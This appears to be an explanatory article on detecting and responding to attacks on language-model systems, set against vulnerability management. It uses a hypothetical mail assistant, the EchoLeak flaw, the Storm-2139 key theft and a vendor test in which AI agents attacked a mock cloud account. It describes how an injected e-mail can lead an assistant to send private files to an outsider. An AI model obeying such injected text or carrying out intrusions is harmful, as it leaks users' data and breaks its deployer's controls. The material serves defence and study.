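# Detecting and responding to attacks that get past the defences of AI systems

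## AI systems as targets, and the security controls around them

Detection and response is the part of computer security that deals with attacks that get past a system's defences. Detection means inferring from recorded evidence that an attack is under way or has already happened. People and software then respond by containing the attack, removing its traces, restoring service and informing those affected. Security teams have long done this work for ordinary computers and networks, and they now also do it for AI systems, especially products built on large language models. These models are the programs behind chatbots, and they learn to produce text from very large collections of existing text.

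What an attack on a language model can achieve depends heavily on the system around the model. A model that only writes can produce dangerous or false text, but many companies now let the same model open files, search databases and send mail, so a mistake in its text can lead to a wrong action. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, observe that the same string of words may do nothing in an isolated chatbot but cause serious harm in a system with permission to change a database.

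### The parts of a deployed AI system

Staff at a hypothetical company use an AI assistant that reads their mail and files and can send mail. Such a product usually involves two organisations: the provider, which runs the model, and the deployer, which builds the model into a product or uses it. Here, the company is the deployer.

The model at the centre of the system is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that are fixed by training. It takes in text and produces text. The developer places standing instructions in plain language, called the system prompt, ahead of each request. For example, the developer might write that the model is a mail assistant and should not send contracts outside the company. The employee's request comes next. If the answer depends on company documents, a retriever converts the request into a list of numbers, searches an index for passages with similar lists,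 and adds those passages to the model's input. The input may also contain memory, which includes the earlier conversation, intermediate results and, in some products, notes kept from one session to the next.

A tool is software that the model can call by writing text in a fixed format, for instance to search a mailbox, open a file or send a message. An agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools. *SoK* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, describes an agent's operation as a loop: plan a step, select a tool, execute the call, update the stored state, and repeat until the agent reaches the goal, exhausts its budget or refuses. If an employee asks the assistant to send a colleague the latest supplier quotation, it goes through this loop several times, first to search the mailbox, then to open the attachment, and then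 to write and send the message.

The assistant needs credentials for these calls, which are the keys and tokens that identify it to the mail server, and the company needs its own key to use the provider's model. The system can also log requests, outputs, tool calls and settings. Security teams call these records telemetry and depend on them to detect attacks, so an attacker has a reason to target them too. Dehghantanha and Homayoun raise the case of an attacker who hides the evidence of an attack, so that an investigator can no longer trust the logs.

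The same survey separates the components whose compromise would undermine the whole system from the material that engineers should treat as hostile. The components are the model's weights and system prompt, the software that runs and restricts tool calls, the credential store, and the index of the company's documents. The material to treat as hostile includes user input, outside content and tool results. Even the model's own output needs checking before anything executes it. This division is awkward for a mail assistant because its job is to read material that should be treated as hostile, and anyone who knows an employee's address can send it text.

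### Five kinds of attack

NIST (2025), the American standards agency, traces many weaknesses of language-model applications to a design in which data and instructions reach the model through the same channel. It compares this to SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which text that a visitor enters on a website runs as a database command. In prompt injection, an attacker exploits the shared channel by placing text in the model's input that makes it follow the attacker's instructions instead of its operator's or user's. The attacker may type this text directly. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker leaves it in a web page, document or e-mail that the system will read later, so the attacker never needs to log in to the system. In the invented company, an outsider could send an employee an e-mail containing instructions meant for the assistant. When the employee asks for a summary of the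 morning's mail, the assistant could follow those instructions and send the outsider a file.

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce output its safeguards should block. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang distinguish it from prompt injection: a jailbreak violates the model's safety policies, while an injection passes off the attacker's content as instructions. They note that the two overlap, since an attacker may inject text in order to jailbreak the model. The difference matters to an investigator because a jailbreak usually comes from a user who wanted the forbidden output, while in an indirect injection the account in the log belongs to a victim who asked for something ordinary.

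Poisoning happens earlier, in the material that a model learns from or consults. In data poisoning, attackers can plant their own pages on the public websites from which developers gather training text. Deployers also use models that third parties have trained or adapted, and a malicious supplier can build unwanted behaviour into the weights, which is called model poisoning. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang consider the word "poisoning" insufficient on its own, because the poisoned object may be training data, a collection of documents for retrieval, the description of a tool, the assistant's memory or even the monitoring logs. The repair depends on which of these was poisoned, since cleaning a shared folder is a very different job from replacing a model.

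Model extraction is an attempt to learn a model's internal details, or to build a copy of it, by sending it queries and studying the answers. NIST, citing earlier research, reports that this method cannot produce an exact copy, and attackers instead aim for a substitute that performs about as well. The copy may be valuable in itself, and it also helps with further attacks because some of the strongest methods require knowledge of the weights. Providers can limit the number of queries or look for suspicious ones, but NIST warns that a motivated attacker with enough resources can get around both measures.

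The last kind of attack doesn't require tricking the model, because an access key works for anyone who holds it. Hackread's *Microsoft Disrupts Storm-2139 for LLMjacking and Azure AI Exploitation* defines "LLMjacking" as the hijacking of language models with stolen keys. In February 2025, Microsoft publicly named four people it connected with such a scheme. According to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Exposes LLMjacking Cybercriminals Behind Azure AI Abuse Scheme* (2025), the network, which Microsoft tracks as Storm-2139, used customers' exposed credentials to access AI services, including Microsoft's, and produce offensive and harmful content. A request made with a stolen key appears to come from the customer, so the key alone doesn't reveal the misuse.

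Real attacks combine several methods. A poisoned document can carry an injection, which can trigger a tool that has more permissions than it needs. How long the damage lasts depends on which part of the system the attacker reached. In Dehghantanha and Homayoun's classification, an attack through the prompt ends with the session, whereas poisoned documents stay in the index and corrupted notes stay in memory. Access through an over-broad token lasts as long as the token does.

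### Preventive, detective and corrective controls

A control is any measure that reduces a security risk, whether software, a procedure or a person's job. *Control Functions*, a handbook chapter from the standards body HITRUST, sorts controls by when they act relative to a harmful event. Preventive controls stop it from occurring, detective controls identify it when it occurs, and corrective controls limit its impact afterwards. Some authors split corrective controls into response, which deals with the trouble the event caused, and recovery, which returns systems to their earlier condition.

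The mail assistant might have one of each:

- A preventive control is a filter that examines every message before the model reads it and blocks those that appear to contain injected instructions. A filter or classifier of this kind, which checks a model's inputs, outputs or actions and can block them, is a guardrail. Access rules and safety training are preventive controls too.
- A detective control is a program that reads the log of outgoing mail and alerts the security team when the assistant sends a file to an address with which nobody in the company has ever corresponded.
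- A corrective control is a procedure for withdrawing the assistant's permission to send mail, deleting the planted message and restoring the assistant's memory from an earlier copy.

NIST's *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management* (2025) defines the same terms a little differently. It describes preventive controls as reducing or eliminating instances of a vulnerability (a weakness that an attacker could use), which brings them close to the separate work of finding and patching known flaws. Its detective controls warn of attempted as well as successful attacks, so a log entry about a message that the guardrail blocked is still useful for detection. NIST's example, which doesn't involve AI, is software that monitors access logs and alerts the security team if an insider connects to a customer database without needing to. The outgoing-mail monitor checks an assistant's activity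 in much the same way.

The same technology can fall into more than one of these categories, because they describe what a control does in a particular place. Suppose the company has a classifier that recognises injected instructions. If the company holds each message until the classifier has approved it, the classifier is a preventive control. It is a detective control if the message goes straight to the model and the classifier examines a copy a minute later, by which time the assistant may already have acted. A false alarm interrupts someone's work in the first case and takes up an analyst's time in the second.

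Dehghantanha and Homayoun hold that built-in guardrails help but are not enough, and that operators must assume the model may follow any malicious instruction that reaches it. This is a reason to have detective and corrective controls as well as preventive ones. A bypass is an attack that a preventive control should have stopped but did not. After a bypass, only detective and corrective controls are left.

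### The mail assistant in numbers

Suppose the assistant handles 1,000,000 requests a day and 100 of them are attacks. The base rate, which is the share of all requests that are attacks, is then one in 10,000, or 0.01%. The guardrail stops 90 of the attacks and lets 10 through. These figures are invented to keep the arithmetic simple and are not estimates of real attack rates or guardrail performance.

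A guardrail that stops nine in ten attacks removes most of the danger. But if a system that can read the staff's files and write to outsiders receives a million requests a day, 100 of them attacks, then 10 attacks still get through each day, or 3,650 a year. These are also harder for a detective control to find, because they are rarer in the traffic it must search. If we assume for simplicity that the guardrail never blocks a harmless request, it lets through 999,910 requests a day, of which about one in 100,000 is an attack, compared with one in 10,000 before filtering.

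The 10 are also not a random sample of the original 100, because they are the ones the guardrail failed to recognise. A detector that looks for the same signs in the same text will probably miss many of them too. A monitor on outgoing mail has a better chance of catching them because it checks what the assistant did rather than how the attacker worded the message.

### From intrusion detection to "AI detection and response"

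The idea of monitoring a system for signs of a break-in is decades older than language models. In 1987, the computer scientist Dorothy Denning published a general model of intrusion detection that many later systems built on. She proposed keeping profiles of normal activity, comparing the system's audit records with them, and treating marked departures as possible intrusions. The model did not depend on a particular kind of computer or a particular weakness, so a security team could in principle notice a break-in without knowing which flaw the intruder had used. The mail monitor in the invented company uses the same idea.

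The phrase "detection and response" entered product names through tools for endpoints, which are the workstations, laptops and servers on a network. In July 2013 Chuvakin (2013), then an analyst at the research firm Gartner, settled on "Endpoint Threat Detection & Response" as the name for tools that detect and investigate suspicious activity on endpoints. He chose "threat" because the tools looked for more than malicious software, and "detection and response" because customers used them for both. By 2015 the name had been shortened to "endpoint detection and response", or EDR. *Dr. Anton Chuvakin*, a profile from the security-training organisation SANS, credits him with inventing that term. He originally thought that tools that mainly prevented, blocked or isolated belonged in a separate category, but later usage has blurred this distinction.

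Vendors then applied the phrase to AI. HiddenLayer, a company that sells protection for machine-learning systems, modelled "machine learning detection and response" (MLDR) on EDR. *Safeguarding AI with AI Detection and Response* (Avendano, 2022) explains that EDR monitors activity on a machine and its network, while MLDR monitors a model's incoming requests and the predictions it returns. The examples are mostly classifiers, such as models that detect malicious files or fraudulent payments. The responses include slowing or blocking a requester, altering the scores the model returns, diverting the traffic for study, and calling in a human analyst. The article uses "AI Detection and Response" in its headline but the older name throughout its text, so the company probably changed the label after publication.

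*Introduction to AIDR*, from CrowdStrike, a vendor best known for endpoint security, uses "AI detection and response" much more broadly, to cover models, prompts, agents and the data pipelines that feed them. It also includes finding AI tools that employees use without permission and enforcing company policy on AI, tasks that may not involve an attacker. In the invented company, HiddenLayer's 2022 definition would cover the inputs and outputs of the assistant's model. CrowdStrike's would also cover the assistant's access to files, its use of credentials, and the chatbot that someone in accounts has signed up for privately.

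Both vendors also include prevention. HiddenLayer refers to identifying and preventing attacks, and CrowdStrike describes a product that acts on a malicious prompt before its instructions take effect, as a guardrail does. A buyer therefore cannot tell from the term "detection and response" whether a product would reduce the 10 attacks a day that get through to the mail assistant or help the security team find and contain attacks that have already got through.

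## How detection and response differs from vulnerability management

The company with the mail assistant can also reduce the number of attacks that get through each day, currently 10, by finding and fixing the weaknesses they rely on. This is vulnerability management, the continuing work of finding weaknesses, ranking them, and fixing or accepting them. A weakness counts as a vulnerability whether or not anyone has used it, so a company can do this work all year without being attacked.

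Detection and response starts from something an attacker did. It deals with incidents, which are events that harm or imminently threaten the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a system or its data. In the mail assistant's case, an outsider might read a private file, alter the assistant's memory or stop it from working. The US cybersecurity agency CISA used a narrower definition in a 2024 exercise on AI incidents. According to SecurityWeek, the event also had to disrupt the system's behaviour enough to require intervention. That definition might exclude the quiet theft of one contract, because the assistant would go on working as usual. The broader definition suits detection better because careful attackers try not to disrupt anything.

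### The two kinds of work side by side

| | Vulnerability management | Detection and response |
|---|---|---|
| Object | A weakness in a system | An adversary's act |
| Trigger | A scan, a security test, a researcher's report or a supplier's notice | An alert, a complaint or an odd entry in a log |
| Evidence | A software version, a setting, or a test that reproduces the weakness | Telemetry from the time of the attack, such as inputs, outputs, tool calls and logins |
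| Clock | Starts when someone finds or reports the weakness | Starts with the attacker's first action, usually before the defenders know of it |
| Measure of success | How many serious weaknesses the team repairs, and how soon | How many attacks the team notices, how soon it contains them, and how much damage they do |
| Done when | The team has repaired the weakness and checked the repair, or a manager has accepted the risk | The attacker has lost access, service is back to normal, and those affected know what happened |

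A tester who doubts a report of a weakness can try the attack again, because the weakness is still there. An investigator is studying an attack that happened once and depends on what the system logged at the time. If nobody kept the assistant's tool calls, no later test will show which files it opened. AI systems make investigation harder still. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants at a May 2026 NIST workshop said incidents are hard to reproduce because an AI system may produce different outputs under similar conditions. This variation also makes it harder to confirm in vulnerability management that a repair worked. If an attack used to work one time in 20 and fails 10 times after a repair, the tester has learned very little, because there was about a 60% chance of 10 failures in a row even without the repair.

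The time measures are also easy to confuse, because both kinds of work have one called something like "time to respond". In GCVE (2025), a European vulnerability database, "time to patch" starts when the supplier or a coordinating body learns of a flaw, and "time to exploit" starts at the earliest discovery or report. Both measures follow the flaw across all its users, whereas a detection team tries to shorten the time an intruder spends inside one particular company.

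Delays in vulnerability management create more work for detection and response. *The National Vulnerability Database in an Age of AI* (Leiserson, Lord and Zabierek, October 2026) warned that AI-driven threats are outpacing traditional vulnerability management. The paper responded to a NIST request for ideas on modernising the database, the main American catalogue of known flaws. If attackers start to use flaws sooner after discovery, more repairs will arrive too late to prevent attacks, and defenders will have to rely on detection to catch those attacks.

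### Where the NIST framework puts each

NIST's Cybersecurity Framework 2.0, a voluntary guide from February 2024, groups the aims of a security programme into six functions: Govern, Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover. Govern covers policy and responsibilities for the other five. Identify includes finding, recording and ranking weaknesses, as well as handling reports from outside researchers. Protect includes maintaining software, such as by installing patches. The remaining three functions deal with attacks. Detect covers monitoring and the analysis of suspicious events, Respond covers investigation, containment and notification, and Recover covers restoring systems and data.

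A test showing that the mail assistant follows instructions in outsiders' mail belongs under Identify, and taking away its permission to send attachments belongs under Protect. An alert about a file sent to an unknown address belongs under Detect, cancelling the assistant's access token under Respond, and restoring its memory from a clean copy under Recover. A company has to do all five all the time, rather than one after another.

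NIST used to separate detection and response from vulnerability management less clearly. Version 1.1 of its Cybersecurity Framework, from 2018, listed vulnerability scans under Detect and dealing with newly found vulnerabilities under Respond. Version 2.0 moved both to Identify. The change makes sense because a scan can find a weakness without showing whether anyone has exploited it.

NIST has also begun to adapt the framework to AI. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) applies the six functions to securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attackers who use AI. It is meant to supplement an existing cybersecurity programme. Its most relevant addition here is that AI vulnerabilities tend to depend more on context than those of other computer systems, and to be harder to predict, identify, verify,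 diagnose and document. Some are inherent to the model or its training data, which makes them difficult to mitigate even after someone has identified them.

That makes vulnerability management harder, because it relies on describing, checking and repairing flaws. Megas and colleagues still keep a separate table for each of the six functions. They treat AI as a reason to do more under each function, and they keep the handling of flaws separate from the handling of attacks.

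The Cyber AI Profile is still a preliminary draft. NIST published it on 16 December 2025, took comments until the end of January 2026, and said it planned a fuller public draft for later that year. In August, Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2026) were still gathering material for the "next draft" in *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop*. In mid-November 2026, the project's web page, NIST's *Cyber SI Profile*, gave the status as "Reviewing Comments" and listed neither a later draft nor a final version. The name has changed because the Trump administration refers to AI as "super intelligence", or SI.

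NIST has similar plans for its main guide to incident response, SP 800-61. Nelson (2026), in *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, explains that the 2025 edition applies the Cybersecurity Framework to incident response teams. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, the agency is considering a Part A on cybersecurity incidents that involve AI systems, and possibly a Part B on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions that may cause harm. It has set no deadlines. A Part B would extend incident response to events with no attacker, such as an assistant that deletes a mailbox by mistake.

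### A known flaw that nobody has used

The two kinds of work are easier to tell apart if we consider the state of the flaw separately from the attacker's behaviour. In the simplest case, defenders know about a flaw and no attacker has used it. One example is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers questions using a customer's mail and files, much like the invented company's assistant.

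Researchers at Aim Labs, part of Aim Security, found that an outsider could get data out of Copilot by sending its user an e-mail, without the user clicking on anything. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, Aim Labs told Microsoft in January 2025, Microsoft completed the repair in May, and Aim Labs published its findings on 11 June. Microsoft issued an advisory the same day. It described the flaw as "AI command injection" and rated it critical, according to SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot*. The flaw is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in CVE, the public list of known vulnerabilities. Customers had nothing to install because Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers.

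GCVE's record for EchoLeak lists two severity scores, 9.3 out of 10 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the National Vulnerability Database. Microsoft assumed that an attack could reach beyond the flawed component and alter some data, while the database's staff assumed neither. The scores help a team decide what to repair first, but they measure how bad an attack could be and don't show whether attackers have used the flaw.

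SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot 'zero-click' vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reported Microsoft's statement that nobody had exploited the flaw "in the wild", meaning against real victims. CISA's entry in the CVE record, dated 14 June 2025, reads "Exploitation: none". CISA uses that value when it knows of no active attacks and no public working example, so the entry shows only that CISA had no evidence of exploitation. To rule out earlier attacks, Microsoft would have had to search its logs for traces of them, going back to before January, when the researchers reported the flaw. That search would be detection, even though a vulnerability report prompted it.

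The record also includes a statistical forecast, which in November 2026 put the chance of exploitation within the next 30 days at about 7%, higher than for 94% of the flaws it scores. Microsoft had repaired its own servers eighteen months earlier. Such a forecast may help to rank thousands of flaws that customers must patch themselves, but it provides little information about a hosted product that the supplier has already repaired, and none about whether anyone attacked it in the spring of 2025.

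### A known flaw in use

Suppose the assistant uses another company's software to open attachments. On Monday the supplier announces a flaw and releases an update. Attackers had been using the flaw since Saturday, and one of them had copied the token the assistant uses to log in to the mail server. The company running the assistant installs the update on Tuesday and closes the item in its list of flaws.

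The attacker still has the token, and it still works after the update. The update prevents new break-ins by the same route, but the existing one continues until someone notices the unusual logins and cancels the token. The update and detection and response are all necessary, and a team that only installs the update may wrongly believe it has finished.

Evidence that attackers have used a flaw also affects how soon organisations repair it. CISA keeps a public catalogue of such flaws, and many organisations repair those first. An incident at one company can therefore move a flaw to the top of the repair list at another that has seen no attack.

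GCVE counts a proof of concept, a working example that a researcher has released, as a public exploit and not as exploitation. Its release makes attacks more likely, but a team that treated every proof of concept as an incident would spend its time investigating attacks that had not happened.

### An unknown flaw in use

Vulnerability management can't address a flaw that no defender has heard of, because there is no entry to rank and no update to install. If an attacker uses such a flaw, the company can only catch the attack by noticing what the attacker does. This is why Denning designed her 1987 model to work without knowledge of the particular weakness.

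One method is to plant a decoy, such as a password for an account that nobody uses. No honest employee has a reason to touch it, so any use is suspicious regardless of how the intruder got in. Help Net Security's *“Context bombs” can frustrate AI-driven attacks, researchers found* describes a test by Tracebit, a company that sells such decoys. Tracebit's researchers built an imitation of a company's cloud account with ten possible attack paths, then had AI agents based on five leading models attack it in 152 runs. Some runs had no decoy. In the others, the decoy also contained text meant to trigger the agents' own safety guardrails and make them stop, which is a prompt injection used for defence. The agents completed at least one attack path in 91% of the runs without a decoy and 15% of the runs with one.

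The decoys raised an alert every time, even when the agent went on to succeed, which is the more useful result for detection. However, the product's seller ran the test in an environment it had built, and an intruder who never touches a decoy triggers no alert. The test does show that defenders can notice an intrusion without first listing the flaws that made it possible.

### An attack that needs no flaw

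The Storm-2139 network used customers' exposed credentials to access AI services. The services worked as designed when they accepted the stolen keys, because the keys were valid, so the provider had no software flaw to fix. To end the misuse, someone had to notice that the activity did not fit the customer and then cancel the key.

An exposed key is itself a weakness, so searching public code for keys and replacing any that are found is vulnerability management. But vulnerability management doesn't cover every attack. For example, an employee of the invented company could use their own login to have the assistant collect client lists for a competitor. No key has leaked, the permissions may be right for the employee's job, and the assistant does what its user asks. The company could narrow the permissions, but somebody has to be able to read the client lists. This attack would not appear on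 a list of flaws, but the company can detect it because the employee's behaviour has changed.

In two of these four situations, vulnerability management cannot address the attack when it happens, because defenders either don't know of a flaw or have none to repair. The EchoLeak case involved a great deal of repair work but no known attack.

### The argument that the distinction collapses for AI

All of this assumes that the owner of a known flaw can repair it. The assumption is doubtful for prompt injection, and one could argue from there that the two kinds of work become one:

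1. Prompt injection is a known vulnerability of systems in which a language model reads untrusted text.
2. Nobody can fully repair it.
3. Managing a vulnerability that nobody can repair consists of detecting its use and limiting the damage.
4. Detecting the use of a vulnerability and limiting the damage is detection and response.

Conclusion: managing the vulnerability of prompt injection is detection and response.

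The best support for the claim that nobody can fix prompt injection comes from *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). He does not draw the conclusion above, but he provides much of the material for it. SQL injection has a reliable fix. A developer can send the database a fixed command with gaps and supply the visitor's text separately to fill them. The database then never treats that text as a command, whatever it contains.

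A language model has no equivalent, because nothing inside it separates instructions from data. It predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from all the text so far. Developers can train a model to prioritise certain instructions, or mark which passages are data, but David C regards these as attempts to add the distinction to a technology that lacks it. He recommends treating the model as "inherently confusable", like an employee with wide access whom outsiders can always talk into misusing that access.

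David C writes in one place that it is "very possible" that prompt injection will never be completely mitigated, and in another that full mitigation is not possible. The more cautious version is easier to defend, because he explains why current models have the problem but does not prove that every future design must have it. In July 2026, Help Net Security described the prevailing view among security researchers as being that nobody can prevent prompt injection. That article provides only weak independent confirmation, because it relies on the NCSC's warning and on the researcher Johann Rehberger, whom David C thanks for discussions. Still, anyone who runs an assistant today can safely work on the assumption that prompt injection can't be fully mitigated.

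The argument fails because managing an unrepairable flaw involves more than detecting its use. David C recommends monitoring, but he also wants developers to limit what the system can do, using safeguards that do not depend on a language model. He cites a rule from an online exchange between Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI security, and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to those of that party. Under this rule, the mail assistant would lose access to private files and the sending tool while reading an outsider's e-mail. An injected instruction could still confuse the model, but the model could not do anything that the outsider couldn't already do.

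This change would make the assistant less convenient, because it could no longer read a supplier's e-mail and forward the right file in one step. But it would reduce the harm even if the company had no detection. If a system cannot tolerate the remaining risk, David C suggests that it may not be a good use for a language model. Removing a tool or withdrawing a product is fairly traditional vulnerability management.

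EchoLeak is also an example of a weakness that can be repaired in a particular product but not in general. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, describes it as an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. The danger arises when one system has private data, exposure to malicious text and a way to send data out. Microsoft closed one route through one product, but the general weakness remains, and the next product with the same combination may need its own report and repair.

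### Whether prompt injection and jailbreaks are vulnerabilities

People use "prompt injection" both for a weakness in the model and for the text an attacker uses to exploit it. David C does this too, writing of prompt injection as a class of vulnerability and also of prompt injection attacks. The claim that prompt injection is a vulnerability depends on this double meaning, and the argument is much less persuasive if the term keeps one meaning throughout. The vulnerability is the model's inability to tell instructions from data, and an injection is an attacker's use of that vulnerability. A company can manage the vulnerability while it investigates injections.

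Vulnerability records include a code for the type of weakness. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry from the Spanish cybersecurity institute, gives EchoLeak the code for command injection, while Microsoft's current record uses the code for a broader family of injection flaws. Both classify EchoLeak as related to SQL injection. David C considers this comparison dangerous because it leads developers to expect the same kind of fix.

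Jailbreaks are more contentious. A jailbreak shows that a safeguard has an exploitable flaw, which fits the definition of a weakness. But a user who gets forbidden text in their own chat has not read or changed anyone else's data or interrupted the service, so they have not violated any of the usual security properties. NIST plans to divide its guidance, and many jailbreaks may fall under the possible Part B, on misuse, although the agency has not yet decided the scope.

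If a provider accepts that a jailbreak reveals a vulnerability, a researcher who reports it can expect the provider to record it, assign someone to it and perhaps set a date for the fix. If the provider sees only a breach of its terms of use, it may close the user's account and leave the model unchanged. It is clearest to treat the model's susceptibility as the vulnerability and each jailbreak as an attack that exploits it, as with prompt injection. Whether a particular attack got past a control is a separate question, and sometimes hard to settle.

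### An open flaw and a closed investigation

Suppose the invented company adds one entry to its list of flaws because the assistant may follow instructions in mail from outsiders. A manager accepts the remaining risk and reviews the entry every three months. The entry may stay open for as long as the company uses the assistant.

Meanwhile, 3,650 attacks a year get past the guardrail. For each attack the team detects, an analyst has to find out which message carried the instructions, what the assistant read and sent, whether anything harmful remains in its memory, and whom the company must inform. The entry in the list contains none of this information, and it rightly stays open after the analyst closes the investigation.

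This is a good reply, but the argument for treating detection and vulnerability management as one job is partly right. When the company can repair a flaw, detection matters most until the repair is in place. When a flaw stays open for years, the company has to pay for detection throughout, and its decision to accept the risk depends on what detection finds. A manager who hears at each review that there were no incidents needs to know whether the team could have detected any. The same people may well do both jobs, but they still need separate records of incidents and flaws, because having no incidents doesn't mean having no flaws, or vice versa.

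### From attack to flaw, and from flaw to alert

Findings from each kind of work help the other. For example, an analyst might trace a stolen contract to instructions hidden in a calendar invitation and discover that the guardrail checks e-mails but not invitations. The theft is an incident, and the missing check is a flaw that nobody had recorded. The analyst adds it to the list of known flaws, the team extends the guardrail to cover invitations, and the company tells the provider in case other customers have the same gap. NIST's framework covers this step under Identify, where it places improvements, including lessons from incidents. The provider may also update its filters within hours to stop similar attacks before a full repair is ready.

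The handover is harder with AI because a useful record of a flaw has to let someone else confirm it. An analyst who has one log entry and cannot make the assistant repeat its mistake may have trouble convincing the provider that the flaw exists. The input alone may not be enough to reproduce the mistake, because the model's version, system prompt, retrieved documents and memory contents can all affect the result. The analyst should save these with the report.

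While a flaw remains unrepaired, a team can write a rule to detect attacks that use it. The team works out what traces such an attack would leave in the logs, then uses the rule to search for them in old logs as well as new activity. In the months between Aim Labs' report of EchoLeak and Microsoft's repair, only Microsoft was in a position to write such a rule, because its customers did not know what to look for.

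David C warns against blocking known phrases because an attacker can rephrase an instruction in endless ways, and alerts triggered by those phrases have the same weakness. He recommends logging enough to identify suspicious activity, potentially including the model's full input and output and its use of tools. He also suggests monitoring failed tool calls, since an attacker will probably need several attempts to perfect an attack, and the early failures may be visible before anything has been stolen.

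For the open entry about outsiders' mail, the invented company could adapt its outgoing mail monitor to raise an alert whenever the assistant reads a message from outside and, in the same task, sends a file to an address that is new to the company. An attacker could not avoid this rule by rephrasing the instructions. The rule would also raise an alert when an employee asks the assistant to answer a new customer's first enquiry and attach a price list, so an analyst would have to check the log to tell such a request from an attack.

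## What counts as an attack that has got past preventive controls

The analyst who checks that log has to decide whether there was an attack at all and, if so, whether it got past a control that should have stopped it. The company also counts its bypasses to judge how well the guardrail works, so a vague definition would distort the count. Usually an attack is a bypass if a preventive control should have stopped it and didn't, but difficult cases are easier to settle with four conditions:

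1. Someone or something acts against the system's rules.
2. The defenders have a preventive control in place and intend it to cover that act.
3. The act goes past the control.
4. The act harms a security objective or puts one at risk.

### Testing the four conditions

A system's rules include its access permissions, its terms of use and any limits the deployer has set on the assistant's task. An outsider may e-mail an employee but has no authority to give the assistant orders, so an e-mail with hidden instructions for the assistant breaks the rules. An attack need not be malicious, although official definitions differ on this. NIST's glossary entry for *attack* requires "malicious activity", while NIST guidance on industrial systems requires only an attempt to gain unauthorised access or to compromise a system. The broader wording is more practical because logs show what an account did but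 rarely why.

The condition about the control's purpose keeps defenders from blaming a control for missing attacks it was not there to stop. A spam filter, for example, has not failed when an employee steals a file. Some definitions tie attacks too closely to controls. VITA's *Attack*, from the glossary of Virginia's state IT agency, defines an attack as an attempt to bypass security controls to compromise data, so taking files from an unprotected server would not count. I think a better term for such a theft is an uncovered attack, meaning one that no preventive control was there to stop. The theft through a calendar invitation was an uncovered attack because the guardrail checked only e-mails.

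Defenders can abuse this condition by claiming, after a miss, that they never intended the control to stop that kind of attack. The company should therefore write down what each control covers before an attack occurs.

An attack counts as having bypassed a control even if another control then stops it. For example, an injected instruction may get past the guardrail and then fail because the mail server's access rule stops it from sending the file. A team that records only stolen files won't learn what the guardrail misses until the other controls fail too. Logging in with a stolen key also counts as a bypass, because the login check is meant to keep out everyone but the customer.

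The last condition excludes trivial rule-breaking, such as an employee persuading the assistant to write a limerick when its system prompt allows only business mail. Preventing dangerous misuse has to count as a security objective here, because a jailbreak may leave confidentiality, integrity and availability intact. Otherwise, a jailbreak that produced weapons instructions in the attacker's own chat would not be a bypass, although providers build guardrails to stop such output. NIST lists misuse attacks as a separate class for generative AI, and the networking company Cisco explains that misuse is an attacker objective in its own right.

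### Attempts, incidents and malfunctions

NIST defines an event as any observable occurrence in a system, which includes every request the mail assistant handles. A few kinds of event matter to the security team:

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Attempt | An act against the rules, whether or not it succeeds | An outsider e-mails instructions to the assistant and the guardrail blocks them |
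| Bypass | An act that meets all four conditions | The instructions get through the guardrail and reach the model |
| Uncovered attack | An attack that no preventive control was there to stop | The instructions arrive in a calendar invitation |
| Incident | An event that harms or imminently threatens confidentiality, integrity or availability | The assistant sends a client list to the outsider |
| Malfunction | A failure in which nobody and nothing acts against the rules | The assistant attaches the wrong quotation to a reply |
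| Permitted but unwelcome use | A use that the owner dislikes but has not forbidden | An employee spends the month's budget on summaries of novels |

One case can fit several of these terms. The theft of the client list is an incident, and also a bypass if the instructions got past the guardrail. A bypass does not always lead to an incident, because a later control may prevent the harm. A malfunction can cause an incident without any attack, for instance if the wrong quotation contains another customer's prices.

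NIST's *Computer Security Incident* includes a broader definition, which the agency uses in its incident-response guide. Under it, a violation of security policy or acceptable-use policy counts as an incident even if it does no harm. Most jailbreaks would then be incidents, and so would an employee using the assistant to write a private letter, if company policy reserved it for business. This breadth is a good reason for a security team to keep the narrower definition.

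### CISA's definition for its 2024 exercise

In June 2024, CISA brought officials and companies together to practise responding to an AI security incident. The exercise concerned incidents that actually or imminently jeopardise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system, or of other systems it enables or creates (Friedman, 2024, *CISA, industry partners conduct artificial intelligence tabletop exercise to inform upcoming playbook*).

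This definition requires damage, but it doesn't require the attack to have got past any controls. An attack on an unprotected system could qualify, while an injected e-mail that got through the guardrail and did nothing would not. The definition also covers damage to other systems, which is useful for agents. If the mail assistant deleted files on a separate server, the damage would count even though the assistant still worked.

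CISA also requires a disruption serious enough to need intervention, which causes problems when a team measures its own detection. NIST once had a similar requirement. NIST's *cybersecurity incident* gives the 2018 framework's definition as an event that someone has determined to have an impact requiring response and recovery. Suppose 10 attacks get past the guardrail, each ends in a stolen file, and the team notices two. The team has found 20% of the bypasses, but if an incident exists only once someone has determined its impact, there were only two incidents and the team found both.

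However, CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* explains that its two exercises had the different purpose of sharing information and coordinating between organisations. A high threshold makes sense for deciding when to call in other companies and the government.

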